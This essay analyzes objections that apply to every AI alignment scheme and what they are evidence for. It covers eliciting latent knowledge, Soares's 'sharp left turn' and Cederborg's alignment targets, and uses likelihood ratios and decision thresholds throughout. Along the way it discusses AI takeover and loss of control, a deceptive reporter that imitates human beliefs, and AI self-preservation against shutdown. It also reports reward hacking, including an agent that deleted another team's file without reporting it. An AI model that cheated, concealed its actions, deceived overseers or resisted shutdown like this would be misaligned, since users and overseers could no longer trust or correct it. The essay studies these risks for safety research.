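# Objections That Apply to Every AI Alignment Scheme, and What They Are Evidence For

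## Alignment schemes, objections to them, and the probability needed to weigh them

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to do what its developers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the one they really want. An alignment scheme is a proposed method for aligning an advanced system. Researchers have proposed many schemes, and some of the objections critics have raised against one scheme apply equally well to all the others. Working out what such an objection is evidence for takes a few definitions and some elementary probability.

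*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three uses of the word "alignment". Under "task reliability", an aligned system competently does what people ask of it. Under "social judiciousness", it does not create or worsen harmful social trends in the setting where people use it. Under "takeover avoidance", a highly capable system does not steer the world toward outcomes that humans would reject. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a model to make fewer factual errors helps make it reliable and limit misinformation, but a researcher worried about takeover may object that it makes the system more capable but no safer.

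Objections that apply to every scheme come mostly from the debate over AI takeover. In that debate, the aim of alignment is still for a system to do what its developers or users intend, but a scheme has to work even in systems so powerful that a failure could be permanent. A system that meets this standard could still do harm by faithfully carrying out a malicious user's wishes.

Catastrophe, in this debate, means the severe end of what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. At worst, humanity is marginalized or goes extinct. Experts disagree about whether this is plausible, largely because they have different expectations about future systems' abilities, behavior and uses. The report lists three conditions for such an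 outcome. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. An alignment scheme works on the propensity, so it can fail without causing a catastrophe if the system is too weak or too closely confined to do much damage.

An AI can develop a bad propensity without anyone designing it. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but not at producing correct answers.

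Reinforcement learning from human feedback and debate are two examples of alignment schemes. In the first, people judge a model's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they prefer more probable. In the second, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that human feedback relies on the assumption that raters can recognize good performance, and debate on the assumption that it is easier to argue for a truth than for a falsehood.

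### Proposing a scheme and attacking it

Critics start with assumptions like these. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns the criticism into a game between a "builder," who proposes a way of training a system, and a "breaker," who describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then says what good behavior would look like in that situation, and the breaker describes some bad behavior that the same training could produce instead. If the builder can show that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself, the breaker has to find another story. Otherwise, the builder needs another scheme.

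"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. But a video can look good because something has interfered with the camera. To detect this, the builder adds a component, the "reporter", which answers questions about what is really happening in the room. The builder trains it on cases simple enough for people to be confident of the right answer, and hopes that it will keep answering truthfully in harder cases.

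The breaker replies with a different reporter, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. People's beliefs are correct in the training cases, so this reporter and the truthful one give identical answers there, and training cannot favor the truthful one. Their answers differ only when the AI finds a way of tampering that no human would notice, which is the case where people need the reporter to be truthful.

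The breaker can defeat the scheme with any plausible story of this failure, without showing that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this severe standard because they feared that a strategy that works for human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. The standard is a sensible way to look for robust schemes, but a win for the breaker proves only that the scheme can fail in a situation nobody has ruled out. The game was never meant to measure how probable that situation is.

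Repeatedly proposing schemes and objecting to them tends to produce broader objections. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes alternating between thinking of a scheme and thinking of a story about how it fails. Where he can, he looks for a story that defeats a whole class of schemes. If every scheme he has looks doomed and he can't think of another, he tries to merge the failure stories into a single account of why alignment might be impossible. He would also count that as a success, because it would show where the fundamental difficulty lies. He guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of instead finding a scheme for which nobody could tell a plausible story of severe failure.

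A contest on the diamond problem gives some idea of how many proposals one objection can defeat. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* record 197 proposals, which the organizers grouped into families by the counterexample that defeats each. One family tried to catch the imitating reporter by its resemblance to a model that predicts human behavior. Some entrants wanted to train a second model on the reporter's internal activity, some wanted to measure how small a change would turn the reporter into a good predictor of people, and others wanted to look for similar structure. The same counterexample defeated all of these methods because they all relied on that resemblance. It was an imitating reporter with its workings scrambled so that nobody could easily adapt it to any other task.

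A critic can take the same step with alignment as a whole. One complaint about human feedback is that raters might approve of everything a system does while they can still follow its work, only for it to behave differently once it has outgrown them. Without the raters, the complaint becomes that a system may behave well in training and differently once it is far more capable, whoever or whatever supplied the training signal. This applies to debate too, where a model rewarded for honest arguments in training might not stay honest outside it. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and judged all but one vulnerable to dangerous generalization from training. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiment.

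The objection could apply to every scheme and still be false. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano disputes the part about the leap in capability. He argues that existing methods do not have to preserve good behavior through one drastic jump from low to high intelligence, because developers can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually rises. If he is right, the objection is much weaker against every scheme that trains continuously.

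### Three questions for one objection

Suppose the objection is at least partly right. People may then want it to answer any of three questions:

- Which scheme is the best one available?
- How likely is it that any scheme will work?
- Should anyone build the system at all?

Choosing the best scheme requires knowing how the schemes differ. Estimating the chance that any of them works requires knowing how hard the problem is, including the difficulties all the schemes share. Deciding whether to build requires that estimate and other facts, such as what the system would be worth if it worked and what other developers would do in the meantime. For example, Dung and Mai consider a plan to build nothing stronger than the AI of 2010. The plan would be safe, since those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but they don't consider it viable because more capable systems are so valuable that many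 actors would probably build them anyway.

In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano concedes two points that don't help rank one alignment plan above another. He agrees that no current plan has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of iteration. He also agrees that not building powerful AI looks like a difficult policy problem that requires a kind of international coordination that has often failed.

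The central mistake in arguments about objections that apply to every alignment scheme is confusing three questions: which scheme is better, whether any scheme will work, and whether anyone should build the AI. The confusion persists partly because "this is a serious objection" can be true in answer to any of them. A critic who rejects debate because good behavior in training may not last, and then recommends human feedback, has treated a difficulty for the whole field as a defect of debate. A defender may reply that the objection applies to every scheme and so can be ignored. That reply sometimes rests on a fair suspicion that an argument against everything must be faulty somewhere, but the objection may also be the best reason anyone has to doubt that any scheme will work. Someone who goes straight from "no scheme is likely to work" to "nobody should build it" still has to explain what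 would be lost by not building it and who would comply.

### Conditional probability, odds and likelihood ratios

Keeping the questions apart in practice takes a little arithmetic, and a medical test is the easiest place to learn it. Suppose that 4% of the people in a screening program have a certain disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 7.5% of those who do not. Out of 1,000 people, the expected numbers are:

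| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Healthy | 72 | 888 | 960 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. The notation P(A | B) means "the probability of A given B", and the definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

In the table, P(positive | ill) is 36/40, or 0.90, while P(ill | positive) is 36/108, or one third. Although the test detects nine out of ten cases, most people with a positive result are healthy because healthy people far outnumber ill ones.

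Two rules follow from the definition. Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A | B), so the probability that a person is ill and tests positive is 0.04 × 0.90 = 0.036. And when something can happen in either of two situations that exclude each other, its overall probability is the sum over both. The probability of a positive test is therefore

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.075 = 0.036 + 0.072 = 0.108,

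which matches the 108 people in the table.

Odds are another way to express a probability. If a claim has probability *p*, the odds on it are *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 0.04 corresponds to odds of 0.04/0.96, or 1 to 24. To convert odds back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. Odds of 1 to 2 are 0.5, so the probability is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

The use of odds is that they make it simple to take account of evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a positive test it is 0.90/0.075 = 12. The rule for updating, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds, is

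odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(ill | positive) equals P(ill) × P(positive | ill) / P(positive), and P(healthy | positive) equals P(healthy) × P(positive | healthy) / P(positive). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(positive) and leaves the starting odds times the likelihood ratio. Here the result is 1/24 × 12 = 1/2. Odds of 1 to 2 are a probability of one third, which matches the table. The ratio multiplies the odds, not the probability, so a ratio of 12 does not turn 4% into 48%.

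The same calculation applies to a negative result. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.925, or about 0.11, which lowers the odds in favor from 1:24 to 1:222, a probability of roughly 0.45%.

If 90% of ill people and 90% of healthy people test positive, the ratio is 1 and a positive result is no evidence of illness. People most often go wrong by looking only at the first figure and concluding that a positive result is strong evidence. The starting odds matter just as much as the ratio. If a patient's symptoms already make the disease as likely as not, the odds before the test are 1 to 1, and a positive result with a ratio of 12 raises them to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%.

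Repeated evidence also needs care. After one positive test in the screening program, the odds of illness are 1 to 2. A second positive with the same likelihood ratio would raise them to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%, but only if the two tests err independently among the ill and among the healthy. If the laboratory ran both tests on the same contaminated blood sample, a healthy person who tested positive once would very probably do so again. The second result would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the probability of illness would stay near one third.

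## What makes an objection universal

An objection is universal if it applies to every alignment scheme under consideration, and discriminating if it counts more heavily against some schemes than others. An objection can be both, since it can apply to every scheme and still hurt one far more than the rest. Describing an objection therefore requires stating both its scope, which is the set of schemes it applies to, and its force, which is how much it lowers a given scheme's chance of success.

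### Scope

An objection may apply only to the schemes known today. It may apply to every scheme with a certain feature, such as learning from human judgments, including schemes nobody has thought of yet. Or it may apply to every possible scheme.

An objection can apply to every known scheme, to a class of schemes, or to every possible scheme, and each claim needs a different kind of argument. A critic can establish the first by checking each known scheme, though a newly published one can make the result out of date. For a class, the critic has to show that the feature the schemes share causes the problem. For every possible scheme, the critic needs an argument about something no scheme could do without, which usually means relying on an impossibility theorem and its assumptions.

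A critic who has found a fatal flaw in each of twenty schemes has not shown that every scheme fails, because one the critic hasn't examined may work. The twenty failures are still some evidence that no scheme can work. Suppose that either no scheme can work or about one proposal in fifty would. Twenty failures in a row are certain if no scheme can work, and have a probability of 0.98^20, or about 0.67, if one in fifty would. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.67, or roughly 1.5, so a critic who started out 20% sure that no scheme can work should now be about 27% sure. After a hundred failures, the ratio would be about 7.5 and the probability about 65%.

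Even that is generous, since it assumes that the proposals fail independently. In the contest on the diamond problem, one counterexample ruled out a whole family of entries because they all relied on the same resemblance. A tenth failure in such a family adds very little evidence to the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's critics have accused him of moving from the narrow claim to a much wider one. In 2022 he published a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities, would kill everyone. A mathematics graduate student, commenting under Christiano's reply, complained that Yudkowsky equivocates between arguing that alignment is hard, or that a given approach doesn't obviously solve it, and arguing that the approach is doomed, or that nobody can solve the problem in the time available.

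Yudkowsky explicitly left the broadest claim, that alignment is impossible in principle, off his list. He wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He argued that humanity is not on course to find the methods in that textbook in time, and has to get them right on the first attempt that really matters.

The disclaimer does not fully answer the complaint, because the complaint was about the time limit. "No known scheme clearly works" and "no scheme will be ready in time" are both weaker than "no scheme is possible", but to get from the first to the second, Yudkowsky needs a further premise about what researchers will fail to discover over the coming years. The same commenter thought that a convincing case for pessimism would have to address all the research that people, perhaps with AI assistants, could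 do over decades.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also objects to treating "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try" as if it meant that nobody can learn from earlier experiments and failures. He accepts the first claim but not the second. The two claims differ in how strong they are and in which schemes they affect. Every scheme faces a single critical try, but if nobody could learn from earlier experiments, the schemes that depend on trial and error would suffer most.

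### Force

A shared obstacle is a difficulty that would defeat every scheme. Let u be the probability that one exists and is still unsolved when developers use a scheme, and let q be the scheme's conditional success, meaning its probability of success if no such obstacle remains. The scheme's overall probability of success is then q × (1 − u).

Suppose schemes A, B and C would succeed with probabilities 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 if no obstacle blocked them all, and a good objection raises u, the probability of such an obstacle, from 0.25 to 0.40. The probability that there is no such obstacle then falls from 0.75 to 0.60, so each scheme's chance of success falls to 0.60/0.75, or 80%, of what it was.

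| | Before the objection | After the objection | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.450 | 0.360 | 80% |
| B | 0.338 | 0.270 | 80% |
| C | 0.225 | 0.180 | 80% |
| B with a partial workaround | 0.394 | 0.360 | 91% |

The objection has uniform force in the top three rows because each scheme keeps the same share of its starting figure. A drops by nine percentage points and C by four and a half because A started higher, so the larger drop doesn't show that the objection counts especially against A.

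In the last row, B has a partial workaround that preserves half of its conditional success even if the obstacle is there. Its chance before the objection is 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.225, or about 0.394, and afterwards it is 0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.225 = 0.36. B has now drawn level with A, which was clearly ahead before. The objection still covers all three schemes, and B is still worse off than it was, but anyone choosing between A and B has a good reason to care about it. (Strictly speaking, the obstacle has stopped being a shared one, since it no longer defeats everything.)

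Nobody can measure these probabilities for real schemes, so people judge an objection's force by asking how well each scheme would work if the objection were true.

### One difficulty and a dozen plans

In July 2022, Nate Soares assessed about a dozen alignment plans against one difficulty, which he calls the "sharp left turn", in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. At the time, Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky also worked.

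As Soares describes it, an AI will at some point start to work well in situations far from those in its training. It will master subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. At the same moment, its good behavior will fail to carry over because it was shallow. The AI need not rewrite itself for this to happen, just as humans far surpassed chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

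He supports this mainly with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, and it worked through appetites such as hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Their abilities carried over to a world very different from the one that shaped them, but the "goal" of natural selection did not.

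Soares gives two reasons to expect the same of AI. First, very different kinds of training push a system toward the same abilities, because they all teach it to think accurately and usefully, but nothing comparable pushes it toward the goal its developers intended. Second, a capable system has a reason to survive, whatever its goal is, and this works against any training that taught it to accept being switched off.

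Soares imagines a team that trains a system in video games and simulations. The system follows instructions in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game and answers moral questions correctly, so the team concludes that alignment was easy. The system then goes through what Soares calls the "sharp left turn", when its capabilities generalize further than its alignment. Soares would not count the early successes as much evidence either way. He admits that this is inconvenient, because people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late.

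He thinks that every viable plan will probably have to deal with this problem, but he doesn't conclude that every plan must fail. He says one of his least favorite misconceptions is that he finds alignment extraordinarily difficult. He thinks it is roughly as hard as mastering other scientific fields, and he is pessimistic because so few people are working on the central part.

His verdicts on particular plans differ a good deal:

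- **Truthful AI.** If an AI reliably told the truth, people could ask it whether it was plotting against them. Soares wants to know what would keep it truthful through the turn. He compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a much simpler concept than truth, and nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed even at diamond. He concludes that the plan assumes a solution to the hard problem.
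- **Eliciting latent knowledge.** This plan relies on the truthful "reporter" from the diamond problem. Soares foresees that much of a system's new ability may come from outside its original training process, as human technology came from culture and not from genes, so further training may be a poor way to correct it. The reporter may also lose track of the system's ideas, much as a brain scanner good enough to decode an animal's vision might be useless for following a mathematician's thoughts. If the reporter does keep up, it has probably gone through a sharp left turn of its own, and something has to keep it truthful.
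- **AI services.** Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing the work among many narrow systems, none of which pursues large goals of its own. Soares expects that these systems will either be too limited to matter or that one of them will contain enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem.
- **Interpretability.** Researchers in this field try to work out what is going on inside a model. Soares is all for it, but he thinks it will solve the hard problem only if the tools still work on difficult concepts after the turn, the system happens to have a design that people can aim, and the tools give them a deep enough understanding to do the aiming. He doubts all three.
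- **Natural abstractions.** John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suspects that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, so that even an alien mind would use concepts people could identify. Soares doesn't believe this in the form the plan needs. He nevertheless praises the plan, because success would solve a large part of the problem.

Soares thinks it slightly more plausible that interpretability will succeed wildly enough to aim one of the first AGIs than that natural abstractions will turn out natural enough to do the job. Yet he places current interpretability work in a lower category than natural abstractions, because he is classifying plans by whether they would solve the problem if they achieved their aims, not by how likely they are to achieve them. Someone who wants to pick the plan with the best chance of solving the problem needs to consider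 both.

In a footnote, Soares counts about three MIRI-supported approaches that attack part of the problem, plus natural abstractions and perhaps very ambitious interpretability work. Two more might make things a little safer without addressing the core of the problem. At least nine either assume the problem away or hope to avoid it. So in his view, the objection applies to some plans and not others. MIRI, his own institute, supports most of the work he favors because, he says, it funds or offers to fund most of the people whose research he considers relevant. A skeptic could still wonder whether his sorting reflects MIRI's view of the problem more than the plans themselves.

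If Drexler's narrow AI services did the job, nobody would need to use a system that takes a sharp left turn, so the objection would not apply to his plan. To reject the plan, Soares also has to argue that somebody else's general system will get out of control before people with narrow systems can make the world safe. That may be right, but it is a claim about competition and timing, and a person could accept the sharp left turn without accepting this claim.

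The review is also weaker evidence about the plans than its length suggests. Soares wrote most of it as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warns that he is probably misunderstanding them in important ways. Only his exchange with Stuart Armstrong, who works on getting AI systems to extend human concepts correctly to new situations, uses real quotations. Several researchers disagreed with how he presented them. A co-author of the truthful AI proposal replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. A researcher working on eliciting latent knowledge said their method was meant to be one ingredient of a solution, and that they did not expect to rely on asking an AI whether it was deceiving them, because it might not know. Wentworth wrote that he was not spending most of his time on what Soares had described.

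These replies affect how many plans count as missing the problem. If a proposal was only meant as part of a scheme, counting it as a failed complete scheme makes the field look more uniformly mistaken than it is.

Other replies were about the difficulty itself. Richard Ngo, one of the researchers whose views Soares had imagined, gave the general picture a probability of perhaps 20%. Rohin Shah, another, said that the plans he considered did not engage much with a sharp left turn because he did not expect one, and Christiano did not yet see it as the common bottleneck. To Soares, a plan that ignores the turn assumes the problem away, while to someone who gives the turn a probability of 20%, it has a gap that matters in one case out of five. Both would apply the objection to the same plans, but they would disagree greatly about how much it should lower confidence in them.

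### A problem with one class of targets

Soares thinks that aiming an AGI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. He hopes people can eventually specify a process for working out what humans value and leave the details to the AI. Thomas Cederborg argues that choosing such a process is itself dangerous. He objects to a class of alignment targets, the goals people might want to give an AI. The class consists of proposals to build a powerful, independent AI that takes its goal from the whole human population.

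Any proposal in this class needs a rule for turning the wishes of billions of people into the goals of a single system. People want different things, and they also disagree about how to settle disagreements, so Cederborg denies that a correct rule exists. Rules that sound fair can have terrible results. For example, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer, and Cederborg argues that one version of this rule would lead to something far worse than extinction.

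Because the argument starts from a feature that defines the class, it applies to rules nobody has proposed yet, which checking existing proposals could not achieve. It doesn't apply outside the class. An AI that simply follows its operators' instructions doesn't need to combine everyone's wishes, and one critic told Cederborg that this kind of AI would be easier to build and was more likely to come first. Cederborg answered that this would only postpone the problem, since people could use the obedient AI to gain time and then build one that combines everyone's wishes.

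He also doubts that an obedient AI could make the choice for them. Either it would already have a rule, in which case somebody has made the choice, or it would be unable to notice that it was steering its user toward a disastrous one. Cederborg and Chi, in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, add that it may be hard to build a sufficiently helpful assistant without accidentally fixing part of the target in advance. These are reasons to study the targets early, but the objection still applies to one class of targets and not to every alignment scheme. If Cederborg were right, a training method that reliably gave an AI whatever goal its developers chose would work just as well, though the developers would have more reason to choose carefully.

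Belonging to the class also doesn't determine how bad a particular rule would be. Cederborg reaches his harshest verdict by analyzing one specific proposal, and other rules might do much less damage.

### The same fault in different degrees

Data on present-day AI systems show how much a common fault can vary. The fault is "reward hacking", a system's tendency to find a shortcut to a good score without properly doing the job. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one agent assigned to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

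All 20 models in the test cheated at least occasionally, so the complaint "this model sometimes cheats" has the widest scope it could have in that group. It is close to useless for telling the models apart. The rates are another matter:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
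| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate, 62.8%, is nearly 80 times the lowest, 0.8%. The estimates are rough (the range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so differences between models with similar rates may not be meaningful, but that uncertainty can't explain a gap this large. A company choosing an agent to work unsupervised would be wrong to ignore the large differences just because every model cheats.

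The order of the models also depends on which common fault is tested. Faisal notes that Google's newest models did much better in the same tracker's tests of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced a much narrower spread. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in a set of cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1%. AISI counted actions such as searching the internet for a ready-made answer or attacking a system outside the task as cheating, but cautions that the label does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive. The tasks and models differed from Gray Swan's, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. They do suggest that whether a common fault looks uniform depends partly on which systems are tested.

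Neither set of figures measures how strong an objection is against an alignment scheme. The tests compare finished models, which differ in size, training data, abilities and other ways as well as in how they were aligned. AISI thinks cheating depends largely on training techniques, including alignment training, which would make the choice of scheme matter. To find out how much, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different schemes and give them the same tasks. Soares would still give low cheating rates little weight, since he expects systems to look better and better on such measures before the turn and then fail.

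### Classifying an objection

For most objections, a few questions are enough to settle the scope and get a rough idea of the force:

1. What assumption does the objection attack, and does any known scheme manage without it?
2. If none does, would every possible scheme need that assumption, or only schemes of a certain kind, or is it just common to what people have tried so far?
3. If the objection were true, roughly what share of its earlier chance of success would each scheme keep?

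If the shares are about equal, the force is uniform. If they are far apart, the objection discriminates, however wide its scope.

A system may behave well in training and differently once it is far more capable. This objection applies only to schemes that depend on good behavior carrying over. Most known schemes do, but Scientist AI may not, so the objection covers a large class of schemes but perhaps not all. If Christiano is right about continuous training, the objection is also weaker against some schemes in that class than others. A scheme that allows continuous training would keep more of its chance of success than one that has to get everything right before a single large jump.

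## Why a shared objection leaves the ranking alone but can change the decision

An objection that is equally strong against every scheme doesn't help us choose among them. Each scheme's chance of success is (1 − u) × q, and the objection changes only 1 − u, which is the same for all of them. The table gives the chances of A, B and C for several values of u.

| u | A | B | C | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
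| 0 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 (before the objection) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 (after the objection) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is ahead in every row except the last, where nothing works. If you divide A's chance by B's, the factor 1 − u cancels and leaves 0.60/0.45 for any u below 1. The difference between their chances is (1 − u) × (0.60 − 0.45), so A's lead shrinks from 0.11 to 0.09 when the objection raises u. Choosing the right scheme still matters after the objection, but slightly less.

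The order would also hold if success were worth more under one scheme than another. Suppose A would produce a modest but useful system and B a much more valuable one. Multiplying each scheme's chance of success by the value of that success still leaves the same factor, 1 − u, in both products, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

People don't always choose this way. In an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, subjects chose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but then chose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so under expected utility theory nobody should switch. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) reexamined 143 versions of this experiment and found the common-ratio effect in 85, no effect in 43 and the reverse effect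 in 15. The effect was more common when the experimenters cut the chances steeply, and the objection here cuts them only to 80% of what they were. Still, a research group that promptly drops a cautious scheme for an ambitious one after hearing a shared objection may be making the same switch.

### An option outside the list

Ranking A, B and C is enough for someone who has already decided to use one of them. Suppose that not building the system is also an option, with a value of 0.40 on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and success is 1. Not building is then exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of catastrophe. If every failed scheme ends in catastrophe, a scheme's value is its chance of success.

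Before the objection, building with A is worth 0.45, which is more than the 0.40 from using no scheme. Afterwards it is worth 0.36, so the best decision is to use no scheme, even though A is still the best of the schemes.

To put this generally, let v be the value of not building and q the conditional success of the best scheme. Building is better when

(1 − u) × q > v, or equivalently u < 1 − v/q.

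With v = 0.40 and q = 0.60, the threshold is one third. The objection changes the decision because it moves u from below one third to above it. An objection that raised u from 0.40 to 0.80 would be much worse news but would not change the decision, because not building was already the better choice. Someone who could use only B would have a threshold of about 0.11, so they should have declined to build even before anyone raised the objection.

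The decision changes because the assumed value, 0.40, lies between 0.36 and 0.45. People disagree about the real value by far more than the gap between those two numbers.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares the options by how many years people now alive can expect to live. It assumes an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because better medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. In its simplest model, people launch superintelligence immediately or never. Launching gives more expected years if 1,400 times the chance of survival is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. On the scale used here, not building is worth 40/1,400, or about 0.03. Someone who accepts that value would give up on A only if the objection raised u to about 0.95.

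The result depends heavily on the 1,400 figure. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. Not building is then worth 40/60, or about 0.67, which is more than A would be worth with no shared obstacle. For not building to be worth 0.40, success would have to give people an average total of 100 years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whom Bostrom cites as his opponents, call for a global ban on advanced AI because they consider superintelligence an almost certain disaster. They disagree with Bostrom mostly about the chance of success, and a shared objection bears directly on that chance. If it were below 3%, then even by Bostrom's figures, not building superintelligence would be better.

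Other critics reject the way Bostrom values the outcomes. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, a limit that Bostrom states openly. Counting future generations would probably raise v, because extinction would then destroy much more than the remaining years of the present population. The size of the increase depends on how long humanity would last without superintelligence and how well people would live. Haggstrom also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone takes such a step. Changing v can't capture that demand, because a gamble can be favorable even if nobody has agreed to it.

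Two parties who agree about the risk may still value holding back differently. A country that expects its rival to build anyway has less to gain by stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states, each with a threshold of catastrophic risk above which pausing is its best response. The thresholds depend on the capability gap between the states. Both states pause if the risk is above both thresholds, and both race if it is below them, even though the race may ruin them. A shared objection could therefore raise the estimated risk above one state's threshold but not the other's, so that one pauses while the other keeps racing.

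### What the objection is evidence for

In the example, the same objection seems irrelevant to one choice and decisive for another. The law of likelihood, a principle from the philosophy of statistics, explains how this is possible. The philosopher Ian Hacking named it in 1965, and the statistician Richard Royall later based a method for interpreting data on it. According to the law, an observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first, and the likelihood ratio measures how strong that evidence is.

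On this view, evidence is contrastive, meaning that it always favors one hypothesis over another. The claim "this is evidence against debate" is therefore incomplete until the critic names the alternative.

Suppose critics would find an objection this good with probability 0.60 if there is a shared obstacle and 0.30 if there isn't, whatever else is true of the schemes. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so finding the objection doubles the odds of a shared obstacle from 1:3 to 2:3 and raises the probability of one, u, from 0.25 to 0.40.

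The hypotheses "only A works" and "only B works" each imply that there is no shared obstacle, so the objection has probability 0.30 under both. The ratio is 1, so the objection does not favor either scheme over the other.

The result is different when we compare "no scheme works" with "some scheme works". If some scheme works, the objection again has probability 0.30. Every scheme could fail because of a shared obstacle, or because A, B and C each fail for separate reasons. If those separate failures are independent, the probability of all three is 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.70, or 0.154. Before the objection, the probability that nothing works is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.154, or about 0.37, and the shared obstacle accounts for about 68% of it. If nothing works, the probability of the objection is 0.68 × 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.30, or about 0.50. Dividing this by 0.30 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7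 in favor of "no scheme works".

That calculation needed a starting value for u, but people who favor the law of likelihood often want to avoid starting probabilities. The law as usually stated covers only simple hypotheses, which each give the observation one definite probability. "No scheme works" is a composite hypothesis because it includes both cases with an obstacle and cases without one. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) describes extending the law to composite hypotheses as controversial.

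One way to compare composite hypotheses is to compare the best-fitting member of each and ignore the rest, as Zhang (2009) does in *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses*. In his first example, a new treatment worked for 9 of 17 patients, and the standard treatment was believed to work for about 20%. Royall would compare particular success rates in pairs, but Zhang compares the best-fitting rate above 20% with the best-fitting rate at or below it. He gets a likelihood ratio of 91 in favor of the new treatment being better.

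For the objection, Zhang's method gives a ratio of 0.60/0.30 = 2, a little more than the 1.7 from averaging. The difference can be much larger. If u had started at 0.01, Zhang's method would still give 2, but averaging would give about 1.06, because if every scheme failed, it would almost always be for reasons other than a shared obstacle. Under both methods, the objection is evidence that no scheme works, but averaging is the better way to judge how worried to be.

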